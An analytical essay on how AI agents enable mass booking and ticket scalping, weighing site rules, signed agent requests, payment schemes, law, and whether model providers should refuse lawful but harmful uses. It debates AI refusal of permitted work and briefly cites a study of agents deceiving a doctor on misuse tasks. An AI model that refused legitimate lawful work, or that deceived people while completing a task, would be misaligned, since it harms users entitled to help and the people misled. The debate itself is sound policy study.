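A deposit is much less effective against scalping when slots still go to the fastest applicants. In an example from Hakimov and colleagues, 20 people want 15 slots, each person values a slot at between 10 and 100, and the scalper pays 100 to enter the market. The office charges a deposit of 2, which the scalper loses whenever a fake booking is cancelled. The scalper can still charge 28, sell about 14 slots and expect a profit of 259. Someone who values a slot at 36 has a 21 percent chance of getting one directly and a 97 percent chance through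 the scalper, so paying the scalper is slightly better. The deposit does stop the scalper from holding slots that nobody has bought.

Deposits work better against people who book more than they need than against people who resell every booking. A firm that holds fifty restaurant tables every Friday and cancels forty of them late would lose $800 a week if it were charged $20 for each cancellation. But a diner who cancels late because of illness would also lose $20, and some people can't afford a deposit even if they expect to get it back.

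An auction removes the gap between the original price and the resale price. If the $155 seat were auctioned for about $400, the broker would have no margin and the artist would receive the extra $245. Buyers also wouldn't need to be fast. The game theorists Sandeep Baliga and Jeff Ely designed a gentler version for sports events at Northwestern University, in which the price falls over time and early buyers get back the difference between what they paid and the final price. But any auction shuts out fans who can't afford the resulting price, so an artist who sets a low price to reach them won't want one. Auctioning visa appointments would defeat the purpose of making them free.

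Named tickets make resale harder if somebody checks the names. FIFA held draws for tickets to the 2018 football World Cup, but scalpers still sold them. Hakimov and colleagues note that organisers often announce identity checks but don't carry them out, perhaps because checks cost money and may leave seats empty. The American Economic Association's *Black market for appointments* (2021) reports that the batch system is unlikely to work for major concerts, where checking everyone is too burdensome.

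Hakimov and colleagues suggest checking a few people at random and turning away those whose names don't match their tickets. A simple calculation suggests that a few checks wouldn't be enough. Someone who would pay $450 for certain entry would still pay up to $405 with a one-in-ten chance of being refused. To bring that down to $155, the organiser would have to check about two-thirds of the audience. Fewer checks would be needed if buyers also risked wasting a hotel booking, and more if the resale site promised refunds. Strict checks also create queues at the door and stop people who fall ill from giving their ticket to a friend, unless the seller makes it easy to change the name.

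### Ticketmaster's figures on capped resale

A cap on the resale price lets people recover their money without giving brokers a profit. Live Nation promotes Ticketmaster's Face Value Exchange, which lets artists limit transfers to a marketplace where tickets resell for what the first buyer paid. Live Nation reports that on Billie Eilish's 2025 tour, buyers transferred every ticket in 5 percent of orders where the exchange applied, compared with 40 percent in states whose laws prevent artists from using such tools.

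The states differ in their cities, venues and demand as well as their laws, so the comparison can't isolate the exchange's effect. Brokers can also choose where to buy, and if the exchange drove them to the unrestricted states, it would have raised the 40 percent figure while lowering the other. Because the exchange restricts transfers, some of the fall in transfers is the rule taking effect. Some of the missing transfers would have been gifts, and some resellers may have handed over account passwords instead. Live Nation doesn't report how much fans finally paid, which matters more than how many tickets were transferred. It also chose the tour and has a stake in the result, since it is lobbying for a national standard that would override those state laws and the exchange keeps resale on its own platform. An artist playing several nights at one venue could test the exchange better by choosing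 at random which nights to restrict and then comparing resale prices.

Live Nation also claims that Ticketmaster rejects 99.7 percent of the 25 million sign-up attempts it receives each day, because they come from bots or are for fake accounts. That would leave 75,000 new accounts a day. Live Nation doesn't say how many of those are fake, or how many of the rejected attempts are legitimate. If a tenth of the new accounts were fake, scalpers would still gain 2.7 million accounts a year, about 200 times as many as Key Investment Group allegedly had. If one rejection in a thousand were a mistake, Ticketmaster would turn away about 25,000 legitimate attempts a day, one for every three it accepted.

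A cap on resale prices gives people who only mildly want to go no reason to sell. It also leaves more buyers than returned tickets, so fans' agents may race for each one. The exchange could avoid this by drawing lots among the people waiting.

### How a site can recognise an agent

A site that wants different rules for agents and people must first tell them apart. Websites have usually relied on a visitor's internet address and the name its software reports. But anyone can fake the name, and many unrelated customers of a cloud company may share addresses. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft internet standard from a project called Web Bot Auth, proposes digital signatures instead. Meunier works for Cloudflare, which filters traffic for websites, and Major works for Google. The draft is still under discussion.

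Suppose a fan asks a provider's hosted agent to open a ticket page.

1. The provider has already made a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed web address.
2. When the agent requests the page, the provider's software assembles a short text with the ticket site's name, the address of the public key, the key's identifier, the current time and an expiry time. It also includes a tag that marks the signature as a bot's.
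3. The software signs this text with the private key and sends the signature with the request.
4. The ticket site, or a company such as Cloudflare acting for it, checks that the signature hasn't expired and fetches the public key if it doesn't already have a copy.
5. It rebuilds the signed text from the request and tests the signature with the public key. The test fails if someone has changed a signed part or used a different private key.
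6. The site then applies its own policy. It can admit the agent, limit its requests or refuse it.

The signature in the draft's example lasts about three hours. If it covers only the site's name, anyone who copies it can reuse it on other pages of that site until it expires. Agents can reduce this risk by also signing the page address or by adding a number that works only once.

A valid signature connects the request to a published key, and so to the service that controls it, but doesn't show how many people or accounts are behind the request. Forty purchases for forty families and forty for one reseller can carry equally valid signatures from the same provider. Meunier and Major advise against giving each person a separate key, because websites could use it to track people. They also warn that a missing signature proves nothing, since the request could come from a person, a script or an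 agent whose operator doesn't use the system.

Payment networks add some information about the buyer. Lohe and Allen's *Securing agentic commerce* describes how Visa and Mastercard built their schemes for trusted agents on Web Bot Auth. An agent's developer registers with the network, which lists the agent's public key in a directory. The agent then signs each request, tagging it as browsing or paying, and adds a one-time number so that nobody can reuse the signature. If the customer consents, the agent can also pass on their email address, phone number, loyalty number or a reference for their card account, according to Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol*.

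A ticket site could use the card reference to limit purchases per card account, even when the buyer logs in under several names. But a reseller with ten card accounts would still look like ten buyers, and a free booking may not involve a card.

Trusted-agent schemes could help scalpers if sites use them carelessly. Cloudflare plans a setting that automatically lets every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard bypass a site's other bot protections. This makes sense for a shop with plenty of stock, but at a concert sale it would admit a reseller's registered agent as readily as a fan's.

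Mastercard also has a system called Verifiable Intent, developed with Google and introduced in March in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026). According to The Paypers, a payments publication, it records who the customer is, what they told the agent to do, what they consented to and what the agent did. An instruction to buy the maximum number of tickets to every sold-out show would be strong evidence of scalping. But the parties see the relevant parts of the record only when they need to resolve a problem after a purchase, and a reseller who got the tickets has no reason to report one.

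Virtual waiting rooms reduce the advantage of being fast without identifying anyone. People who arrive before a sale wait on a holding page, and the site then lets them in gradually. If it lets them in in random order, arriving a second early doesn't help, but having more accounts does, so fairness depends on how well the site checks accounts. Suppose 90,000 accounts are waiting and the first 5,000 can buy four tickets each. A fan with one account has a 5.6 percent chance of getting a turn, while a reseller with 1,000 accounts can expect about 56 turns and 222 tickets.

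### Comparing the parties

Each company in the chain has some advantage over the others. The table compares them by what they can see, how much it costs them to act, who their mistakes hurt and whether they want the abuse to stop.

| Party | What it can see | Cost of acting | Whom its mistakes hurt | Wants the abuse to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket seller | Every account, card and order for its events | Low for limits and draws, high for identity checks at the door | Fans who lose a seat | Partly, if it earns fees on resale |
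| Public office | Applicants' names and documents | Low once it has a suitable system | Applicants who can't go elsewhere | Usually |
| Payment network | Card accounts and merchants, but nothing about free bookings | Low for a limit per card, high for judging a buyer's purpose | Cardholders, perhaps at many shops | Weakly |
| Model provider | Instructions and logins of its own customers | Low for counting accounts, high for investigations | Customers who may lose a tool they use for work | Weakly |
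| Resale market | Listings, prices and who receives the money | Low for limits per seller | Fans with a spare ticket | Rarely, because it earns fees |

The issuing site usually does better on the first two tests. It deals with every buyer, whatever software they use, so a lottery or deposit requirement applies to scripts and hired workers as well as to AI agents. Its mistakes can also have narrower effects, because it can refuse one order without cutting someone off from everything else they do with an AI model.

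Ticket sellers do worst on the last test. If the FTC's allegations against Ticketmaster are right, the company could already identify the brokers who exceeded its limits but was unwilling to stop them. The allegations are compatible with Live Nation's figures, because a company can reject millions of fake sign-ups while tolerating a few profitable brokers.

That is a good argument against leaving everything to sellers, but model providers are a poor substitute, because any brokers they banned could go back to ordinary browsers and hired workers. A regulator can demand a seller's records and penalise the seller for ignoring them. Artists with enough bargaining power can also make a draw or an identity check a condition of the sale.

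Public offices more often have the opposite problem, in that they may want to stop scalpers but have nobody who can rebuild their booking pages. IamExpat's *IT specialist tricks Ausländerbehörde booking system to sell appointments online* reports that people were offered normally free appointments at German immigration offices for 40 to 100 euros, when the offices were badly short of staff and digital services. A national government could supply one system for all its offices, which would cost less than each office buying its own.

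Berlin's immigration office now prevents mass booking more simply, by having applicants send a request through a contact form instead of choosing a slot. But The Local reported that some foreigners had previously waited as long as six months, and that the change's effect on waiting times was unclear. A better booking system can share appointments more fairly, but offices need more staff to offer more appointments.

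### A division of labour

The site should set the rules, since it knows what it is giving out and can change how it does so. It should state its limits clearly, including whether they apply per person, household or card, and whether agents are allowed. Where identity checks are practical, it should replace first-come, first-served access with lotteries. Payment networks can help it apply a limit per card account.

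A provider that runs agents would have to sign their requests, stop them from exceeding posted quantity limits or jumping queues, and answer complaints from sites. If a software firm runs the agent and only rents the model, the firm would have to sign the requests and answer complaints, because the model provider doesn't send the requests. These duties are less demanding than judging whether a purchase is good for society, and honest providers would benefit because sites have more reason to admit agents whose operators respond to complaints.

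The reseller who wants forty seats through ten accounts might instead use a provider's hosted agent, on a site with a posted limit of four tickets per person. After the first purchase, when the reseller asks the agent to log in under a second name, it should stop and ask whose account it is. If the reseller lies and the purchases go ahead, the site may notice ten similar orders signed by the same provider. It can send the times and order numbers to the provider, which can check whether one subscriber made them all if it still has the records. The provider could confirm this without naming the customer, and the site could then cancel the tickets and offer them to other fans. A complaint will usually arrive too late to stop a two-minute sale, but the site may have months before the concert to reassign the tickets.

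Providers could make this faster by including a customer code in the signed request. The draft standard lets agents sign extra information, although it doesn't define such a code. If each subscriber had a different code for every website, a ticket site could count one subscriber's purchases without learning their name, and two sites couldn't use the codes to match their records. A carer who books for six people would need an exemption from any limit per subscriber.

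Sites might misuse the complaint system. A shop could report every agent that skips its advertisements, or a ticket company could report customers of a rival resale market. A provider should therefore ask the site which posted limit the customer exceeded and what evidence it has, and let the customer reply.

Some abuse would still get through. Scripts and open-weight agents don't have to sign their requests, and a site can't block all unsigned traffic without also blocking most people's browsers. A reseller can spread accounts over several providers, so that each provider finds only a few. A firm that books fifty restaurant tables exceeds no limit unless the restaurants set one. Where a swimming pool still gives places to whoever clicks first, a family with an agent will keep beating a family without one, even if the agent signs every request and books only one place.

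## Should a private company block what the law allows?

A model provider that refuses to place a ticket order is interfering in a deal between two other parties, whereas a ticket site that cancels the order is enforcing its own rules on its own tickets. The provider hardly needs another reason to refuse if the deal is illegal, but it has to explain why its opinion should count when the deal is lawful.

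### The case for acting

The best argument for blocking lawful abuse has four premises and a conclusion.

1. The provider knowingly supplies the means.
2. The cost falls on people who never agreed to bear it.
3. The provider can reduce that cost cheaply.
4. The law is too slow to deal with the problem.
5. The provider should therefore block the abuse without waiting for a law.

Knowing that customers misuse a service is not always enough to make its supplier legally responsible. Record companies won a $1 billion verdict against the internet provider Cox, which had kept serving subscribers after repeated notices that they were downloading music illegally. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in March 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a company now bears this kind of liability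 only if it encouraged the infringement or tailored its service to it. The case was about copyright, but the Court observed that Congress ordinarily states expressly when one party is liable for another's acts. That would help any provider that the FTC sued under the BOTS Act, which has no clause on supplying tools.

A supplier can share moral responsibility for a harm without breaking any law. Blame is easier to justify if the supplier could reasonably have foreseen the harm and had the power to prevent it. An AI provider meets both conditions if it hosts an agent and keeps running it after noticing forty logins, but probably meets neither if its model wrote a booking script months earlier. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) considers a broader view from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, that everyone who helps to cause a harm is by default fully responsible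 for it, whatever they intended. Taken literally, this would include the company that supplied the reseller's electricity.

Providers also help decide how much supervision an agent gets, and *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) points out that such decisions shift responsibility between developers and users. A provider that designs an agent to open accounts all night without asking anybody can't put all the blame on the customer. But *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns against putting the whole burden on one party, because developers know their models' weaknesses but not how people will use them. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) similarly favours rules that give each party in the chain the share of responsibility it can bear.

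The premise about consent is too broad, because it would make ordinary purchases wrong too. Anyone who buys the last seat takes it from the next person in the queue, who didn't agree to lose it but had no right to it either. The loss becomes a wrong when the buyer breaks a rule that everyone else was following, such as a four-ticket limit, or when a clinic appointment goes unused because a reseller couldn't sell it. These conditions cover a broker with 200 accounts, but not a family whose agent is just quick.

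### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that liability for accidents should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider". The Federalist Society's short explainer *best cost avoider* defines this as the party that can prevent or remedy a problem at the lowest cost. According to Pardolesi and Tassone's *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, he wanted the law to minimise the combined cost of injuries and of avoiding them, the cost of spreading the risk, and the cost of administering the system.

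Suppose that mass booking does $200,000 of harm a month to one group of sites. Investigating suspicious accounts costs the provider $25,000 in reviews and lost business from honest customers, and stops 15 percent of the harm. An automatic count of accounts per subscriber costs it $2,000 and stops 10 percent. Running draws costs the sites $50,000 and stops 80 percent. If the provider acts as well, it stops the same 15 or 10 percent of the remaining harm. These figures are invented and leave out the fees that resellers pay the provider.

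| Who acts | Monthly cost | Harm prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider investigates | $25,000 | $30,000 | $5,000 |
| Provider counts accounts | $2,000 | $20,000 | $18,000 |
| Sites run draws | $50,000 | $160,000 | $110,000 |
| Sites run draws, provider investigates | $75,000 | $166,000 | $91,000 |
| Sites run draws, provider counts accounts | $52,000 | $164,000 | $112,000 |

The sites can prevent the harm here at lower cost than the provider can, and once they act, the provider's investigations cost more than they save. The simple count is still worth doing. If a municipal pool can't rebuild its booking page, the provider may be the one that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, at least for customers who use its agents.

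A provider's block may prevent less harm than estimated, because customers could switch to open models. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) tested agents on misuse tasks in real phone apps and found that small, specialised open models succeeded about as often as commercial ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost about $0.21 a task, while the open models ran on a single consumer graphics card for almost nothing. However, these weren't booking tasks, and somebody still has to set up the model. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that people who run their own models often need suitable hardware and technical skill.

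A block that only sends resellers elsewhere doesn't reduce harm. A provider that wants to avoid complicity still has a reason to refuse, just as a locksmith should refuse to let a burglar into a house even if another locksmith would do it. But the duty not to help knowingly doesn't require the locksmith to investigate every customer. Avoiding complicity is therefore a much stronger reason to stop abuse that a provider has already noticed than to monitor everyone to find more.

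### Is the law slow, or has it decided?

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives some support to the claim that the law lags. The European Union's AI Act puts its most demanding duties to prevent misuse on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, with particular attention to preventing theft of the models. Its duties further down the supply chain address traditional product and security risks more than misuse of agents.

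The absence of a law doesn't always mean that legislators have yet to catch up, though. The Stopping Grinch Bots Act, on retail goods, never passed, so a provider that banned its customers from using agents to buy forty consoles would be imposing a rule that Congress had considered and not adopted. Most bills fail for lack of time or interest, so this doesn't show that Congress approved of the practice, but the provider can't claim to be filling a gap that nobody had noticed. That claim is more convincing for agents that watch for open campsites, which few legislators can have thought about.

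### The case against

The main political objection is that nobody elected these companies to write economic rules. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) examined the terms of several generative AI services and found that all of them made users liable for both their inputs and the outputs. None explained why, or helped users understand how an input could make them responsible for an output. If companies wrote resale rules the same way, customers would bear the consequences of decisions they had no part in.

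A much larger dispute shows how strongly a customer can object to a provider's limits on lawful use. Anthropic's terms for national security work prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused, and the Department of War then declared Claude a supply chain risk and ordered it removed from the Department's systems.

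A federal judge in Northern California found that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026). On September 25, however, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Department's exclusion of Claude by two votes to one, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The appeals court applied a law on government purchasing and didn't hold that providers must allow every lawful use. The Department could also retaliate in ways that a learner driver whose agent stops working can't.

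Companies often refuse lawful business, and a provider's rule applies only to its own customers. The objection to private companies blocking what the law allows is strongest when a few providers dominate the market and all adopt the same rule.

The case against a provider blocking what the law allows is also strongest when the rule depends on a contested idea such as waste. Leslie and Sorensen found that resale produced a net gain, while Shearer doubts that it gets tickets to the people who value them most. A provider that banned resale as wasteful would be taking a side in that dispute on behalf of millions of customers.

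Another objection is that an agent should be loyal to its user. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) defends a user's right to have an agent do what the user may already do by hand. The agent must act under the user's identity and within the user's existing permissions, and the user must be able to revoke its authority. The right doesn't cover getting past security checks or ignoring rate limits, so it protects a fan's agent that buys two tickets within the purchase limit, but not a broker's agent that opens a fifth account to get around that limit. An agent can be loyal within these bounds, just as a good lawyer can argue for a client without forging evidence.

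Zhang and Xu compare letting websites decide whether to admit agents, letting users decide, and requiring websites to admit agents that meet a certified standard. In their model, letting websites shut agents out discourages investment in useful ones, while letting users send any agent they like leaves other people bearing some of the risks. Certification did better than both in 13 of 14 versions of their simulation, but they chose the parameter values to illustrate the argument, so the result isn't evidence of how certification would perform in ticketing. They also suggest holding the provider responsible when its agent ignores rate limits, and the account holder responsible for fraudulent instructions.

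### AI neutrality

A model provider with the power to cut off scalpers could also use it against competitors. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), a paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, proposes a law to prevent this. Model providers sell access to software firms and increasingly compete with them. The paper cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together received 88 percent of business spending on model access in 2025.

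Their main example is Windsurf, a startup whose coding tool relied on Claude. In May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy it. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would lose access to some Claude models. Anthropic said it was reserving capacity for lasting partnerships, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic was also building up its own coding product. In January 2026 it reportedly blocked a customer's customer, xAI, which had been using Claude through the coding tool Cursor. A provider would use the same power to stop a reseller who subscribes to a small firm's shopping assistant.

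The proposed law would forbid "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" among similarly situated customers in price, speed, access or quality. It borrows this language from American telephone law, and would apply whether or not the provider owned or had invested in the customer. A provider could still sell faster service at a higher price. It couldn't, however:

- bundle a model with products that the model doesn't need
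- favour its affiliates when computing power is short
- charge customers for switching to another model or using several
- use a customer's confidential business information to compete with that customer

Providers would also have to publish their prices, their policies on quality of service and their policies on denying service.

Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) supports a rule of this kind, but says little can be expected from Congress or existing antitrust law. It also notes that a software firm that loses one model can often switch to another, including cheap Chinese open models. The easier it is to switch, the less power providers have to harm competitors. But scalpers can switch too, so easier switching also makes scalping bans less effective.

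A neutrality law could still allow bans on abuse. The draft makes an exception for protection against "malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity", which covers a broker who uses fake names or breaks the BOTS Act. It doesn't mention wasteful but legal bookings, so a provider that wanted to stop a firm from holding fifty restaurant tables would have to argue that its rule was reasonable, or that the firm and an ordinary diner were not similarly situated.

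A published limit of ten open restaurant bookings per subscriber would probably be acceptable if it also applied to the provider's own agents and business partners, but secretly slowing down one reservation service would not be. The harder case is a provider that sells advertising to a ticket company and bans agents that help customers resell tickets elsewhere. The provider might be honest about the rule's purpose, but the rule would also help an advertiser. The draft would require the provider to publish the rule, but not to give a banned customer reasons or an appeal. A law meant to prevent such excuses should require both.

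### Who benefits from a faster agent?

An agent can refresh a booking page at nine o'clock for a nurse on a morning shift, or fill in a form for a disabled applicant before it times out. But some families can afford better agents than others. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between having an agent at all, having a good one and having many.

Suppose 1,000 families want 100 campsites, the sites go to the fastest requests, and agents always beat people. If 200 families have equally fast agents, each of those families has a 50 percent chance of getting a site and the other 800 get nothing. If every family has an equally fast agent, each has a 10 percent chance. But if 50 of them pay for a faster one, those 50 all get a site and everyone else's chance falls to about 5 percent. Giving everyone an agent makes the contest fair only if the agents are about equally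 good.

Sharp and colleagues suggest studying "universal basic agency", under which every citizen could have a basic level of help from an AI agent. A public agent could fill in forms and claim benefits for people who now miss out. Wealthier people might still buy a better agent, but limiting agents' capabilities to prevent this might hold back useful innovation. Societies already accept large differences in access to lawyers and financial advisers. It is reasonable to accept more inequality in access to concert seats than to visa appointments.

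If a provider stopped all its agents from watching queues, the nurse would lose that help, but brokers could still use their own scripts. Limiting how many places each person can take is fairer, although only the site can remove the advantage of speed.

### Loyal agents that leave everyone worse off

Agents that serve their users faithfully can produce a bad result even when nobody cheats. *Position* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2025) treats the design of agents as a game, in which each person's best choice depends on what others choose. In its example, two parties use agents to negotiate a contract, and each chooses either a strong, expensive model or a cheap one. The second party can also give its agent a tool for looking up market prices, which improves its bargaining position.

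| Outcome | First party's payoff | Second party's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose strong models, no tool | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |
| Both choose cheap models, second party uses the tool | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| Both choose cheap models after a ban on the tool | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |

Whatever the other party does, the first earns more with a cheap model, and the second earns most with a cheap model and the tool. They therefore earn a total of 7.80, although both would have earned more with strong models and no tool.

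A ban on the tool raises the total to 8.47 but leaves the second party 0.05 worse off, so a ban that helps society can still hurt someone who did nothing wrong. The first party gains 0.72, which is more than enough to compensate the second. The payoffs are invented, so they show that loyal agents can do this, but not how often they do.

Madmon and Tennenholtz propose mediators, who change the rules or incentives so that self-interested choices lead to better results. A mediator can forbid some choices, pay or charge people, recommend coordinated choices, or control what information people receive. A campground's booking site, for example, could limit each agent to one check every ten minutes, or charge a deposit that only people who fail to turn up would lose. It could recommend different campgrounds to different families so they don't all compete for the same one. It could also announce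 when it will next release places, so nobody has a reason to check earlier.

A provider could mediate among its own customers. If 10,000 learner drivers used its hosted agents to look for cancelled driving tests every minute, the provider could instead check once a minute for all of them, reducing 14.4 million checks a day to 1,440. It would then have to decide which learner got each slot, perhaps by lot. Because no learner's agent would be working solely for its user, the provider should ask customers to agree in advance. Learners who used another company's agent would still compete with the group.

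Madmon and Tennenholtz discuss the objection that markets often correct themselves and that intervention can do more harm than good. They reply that researchers should work out when mediation is necessary rather than assume that it always is. Congestion on a free booking site is a good candidate for mediation, because there is no price that can rise to discourage extra requests.

### Utilities, payment companies and web hosts

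English courts have required innkeepers to accept travellers since at least the fourteenth century. American law later imposed duties of equal treatment on telephone companies and, for a time, broadband providers. Comparing a model provider to these utilities works best when the customer is a software firm that buys raw access to a model and can't easily run its product without it. But a provider that hosts an agent takes part in the booking, because the agent decides which button to click, whereas a telephone company carries a caller's words without choosing them.

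Payment companies can restrict lawful trade. In July 2025 the online game store itch.io removed all its adult games from search and browsing after payment companies objected to some of them. For a business that earns a small fee on each sale, dropping a whole category can be cheaper than judging each case. For the same reason, AI providers might ban all automated ticket buying rather than try to separate fans from brokers. The consequences are less comparable, because a shop that can't take cards may have to close, while a customer who loses a booking agent can usually still book by hand, unless a disability makes that difficult.

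Web hosts respond to complaints about particular customers. Under American copyright law, they can avoid liability for users' infringement if they remove material after a valid notice and have a reasonable policy for ending repeat offenders' accounts. An AI provider could treat sites' complaints about ticket limits similarly, with a warning before any ban. But the provider may have no record of a booking to check, whereas a host can look at the page. Hosts also get legal protection for acting on complaints, while AI providers have little legal reason to start doing so. Two justices in the Cox case worried that internet providers would have little reason to keep cooperating without a realistic risk of liability.

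A provider that only sells access to a model is more like a utility. One that runs the agent is more like a web host, and it has better reasons to intervene because it takes part in the booking and has more evidence about it.

### Four positions for a provider

The table compares four rules that a provider could adopt. Each column adds to the one on its left.

| Request | Law only | Plus sites' posted limits | Plus a short list | Plus case-by-case judgment |
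|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use 200 accounts to beat an American arena's ticket limit | Block | Block | Block | Block |
| Use 20 employees' accounts to beat a 150-seat club's limit | Probably allow | Block | Block | Block |
| Resell free public appointments where no law or posted rule forbids it | Allow | Allow | Block | Block |
| Hold fifty restaurant tables and cancel forty, with no posted limit | Allow | Allow | Allow | Probably block |
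| Let a family's agent take a cancelled campsite | Allow | Allow | Allow | Probably allow |

One view is that providers should block only what the law prohibits, because legislatures answer to voters and can hear from fans, brokers and venues with more authority than a provider's policy team. The main objection is that the law leaves serious gaps, such as the club with 150 seats. A defender can reply that legislatures fill gaps, as New York did for restaurant reservations, and that the club can cancel the orders in the meantime. That is a good answer for the club, but a poor one for a consulate that can't tell which bookings are false and so can't cancel them.

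One position is that the provider should enforce the limits a site posts. The site is giving out the places, so the provider doesn't have to decide for itself what is wasteful. This also fits Zhang and Xu's account of loyalty, since a user has no right to exceed the limit by hand either. Sites could write self-serving rules, such as bans on all agents, so the provider can enforce only limits on quantity and the order of a queue, and leave bans on agents to the sites and the courts, as in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity. With that restriction, this is the easiest position to defend, because it stops clear abuse and requires little moral judgment from the provider.

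Some lawful uses do enough harm to people with few alternatives that a provider should block them without waiting for a law or a site's rule, and should publish a short list of them. Reselling free public appointments is the clearest example. Customers could read the list before subscribing, and *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) offers some evidence that they might accept it. In its five studies, consumers preferred AI to humans for upholding rules that others had set, although earlier research had found that people think AI unsuited to moral decisions. The five studies didn't measure how people feel when their own agent refuses a request.

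Even with a list, an unelected company chooses what goes on it and may keep adding to it. To answer this objection, the provider could limit the list to practices that concern essential public services, invite outside comment before adding an entry, and remove an entry if a legislature decides to permit the practice. A ban on reselling appointments should also be worded to cover someone who takes slots first and then looks for buyers, but not an adviser who charges an elderly client for help with the form. Under those conditions, a ban on reselling public appointments is justified. A similar ban for concert tickets would be much harder to justify, because people disagree about whether resale does harm.

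Case-by-case judgment is the only approach that covers the firm with fifty tables, and it could also allow resale that does some good. But the provider doesn't know what each place is worth to everyone who wants it, and neither would people reviewing the difficult cases. Its detectors already make too many mistakes with clearer rules. Customers couldn't predict the provider's decisions, and it could favour its business partners without anyone noticing.

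An agent's judgment is more useful for advising customers than for refusing them. An agent could tell the firm that forty of its fifty tables may stay empty on Friday, and offer to cancel those bookings on Wednesday, while the restaurants can still fill the tables. If the firm wants to keep them all, the restaurants can start charging deposits.
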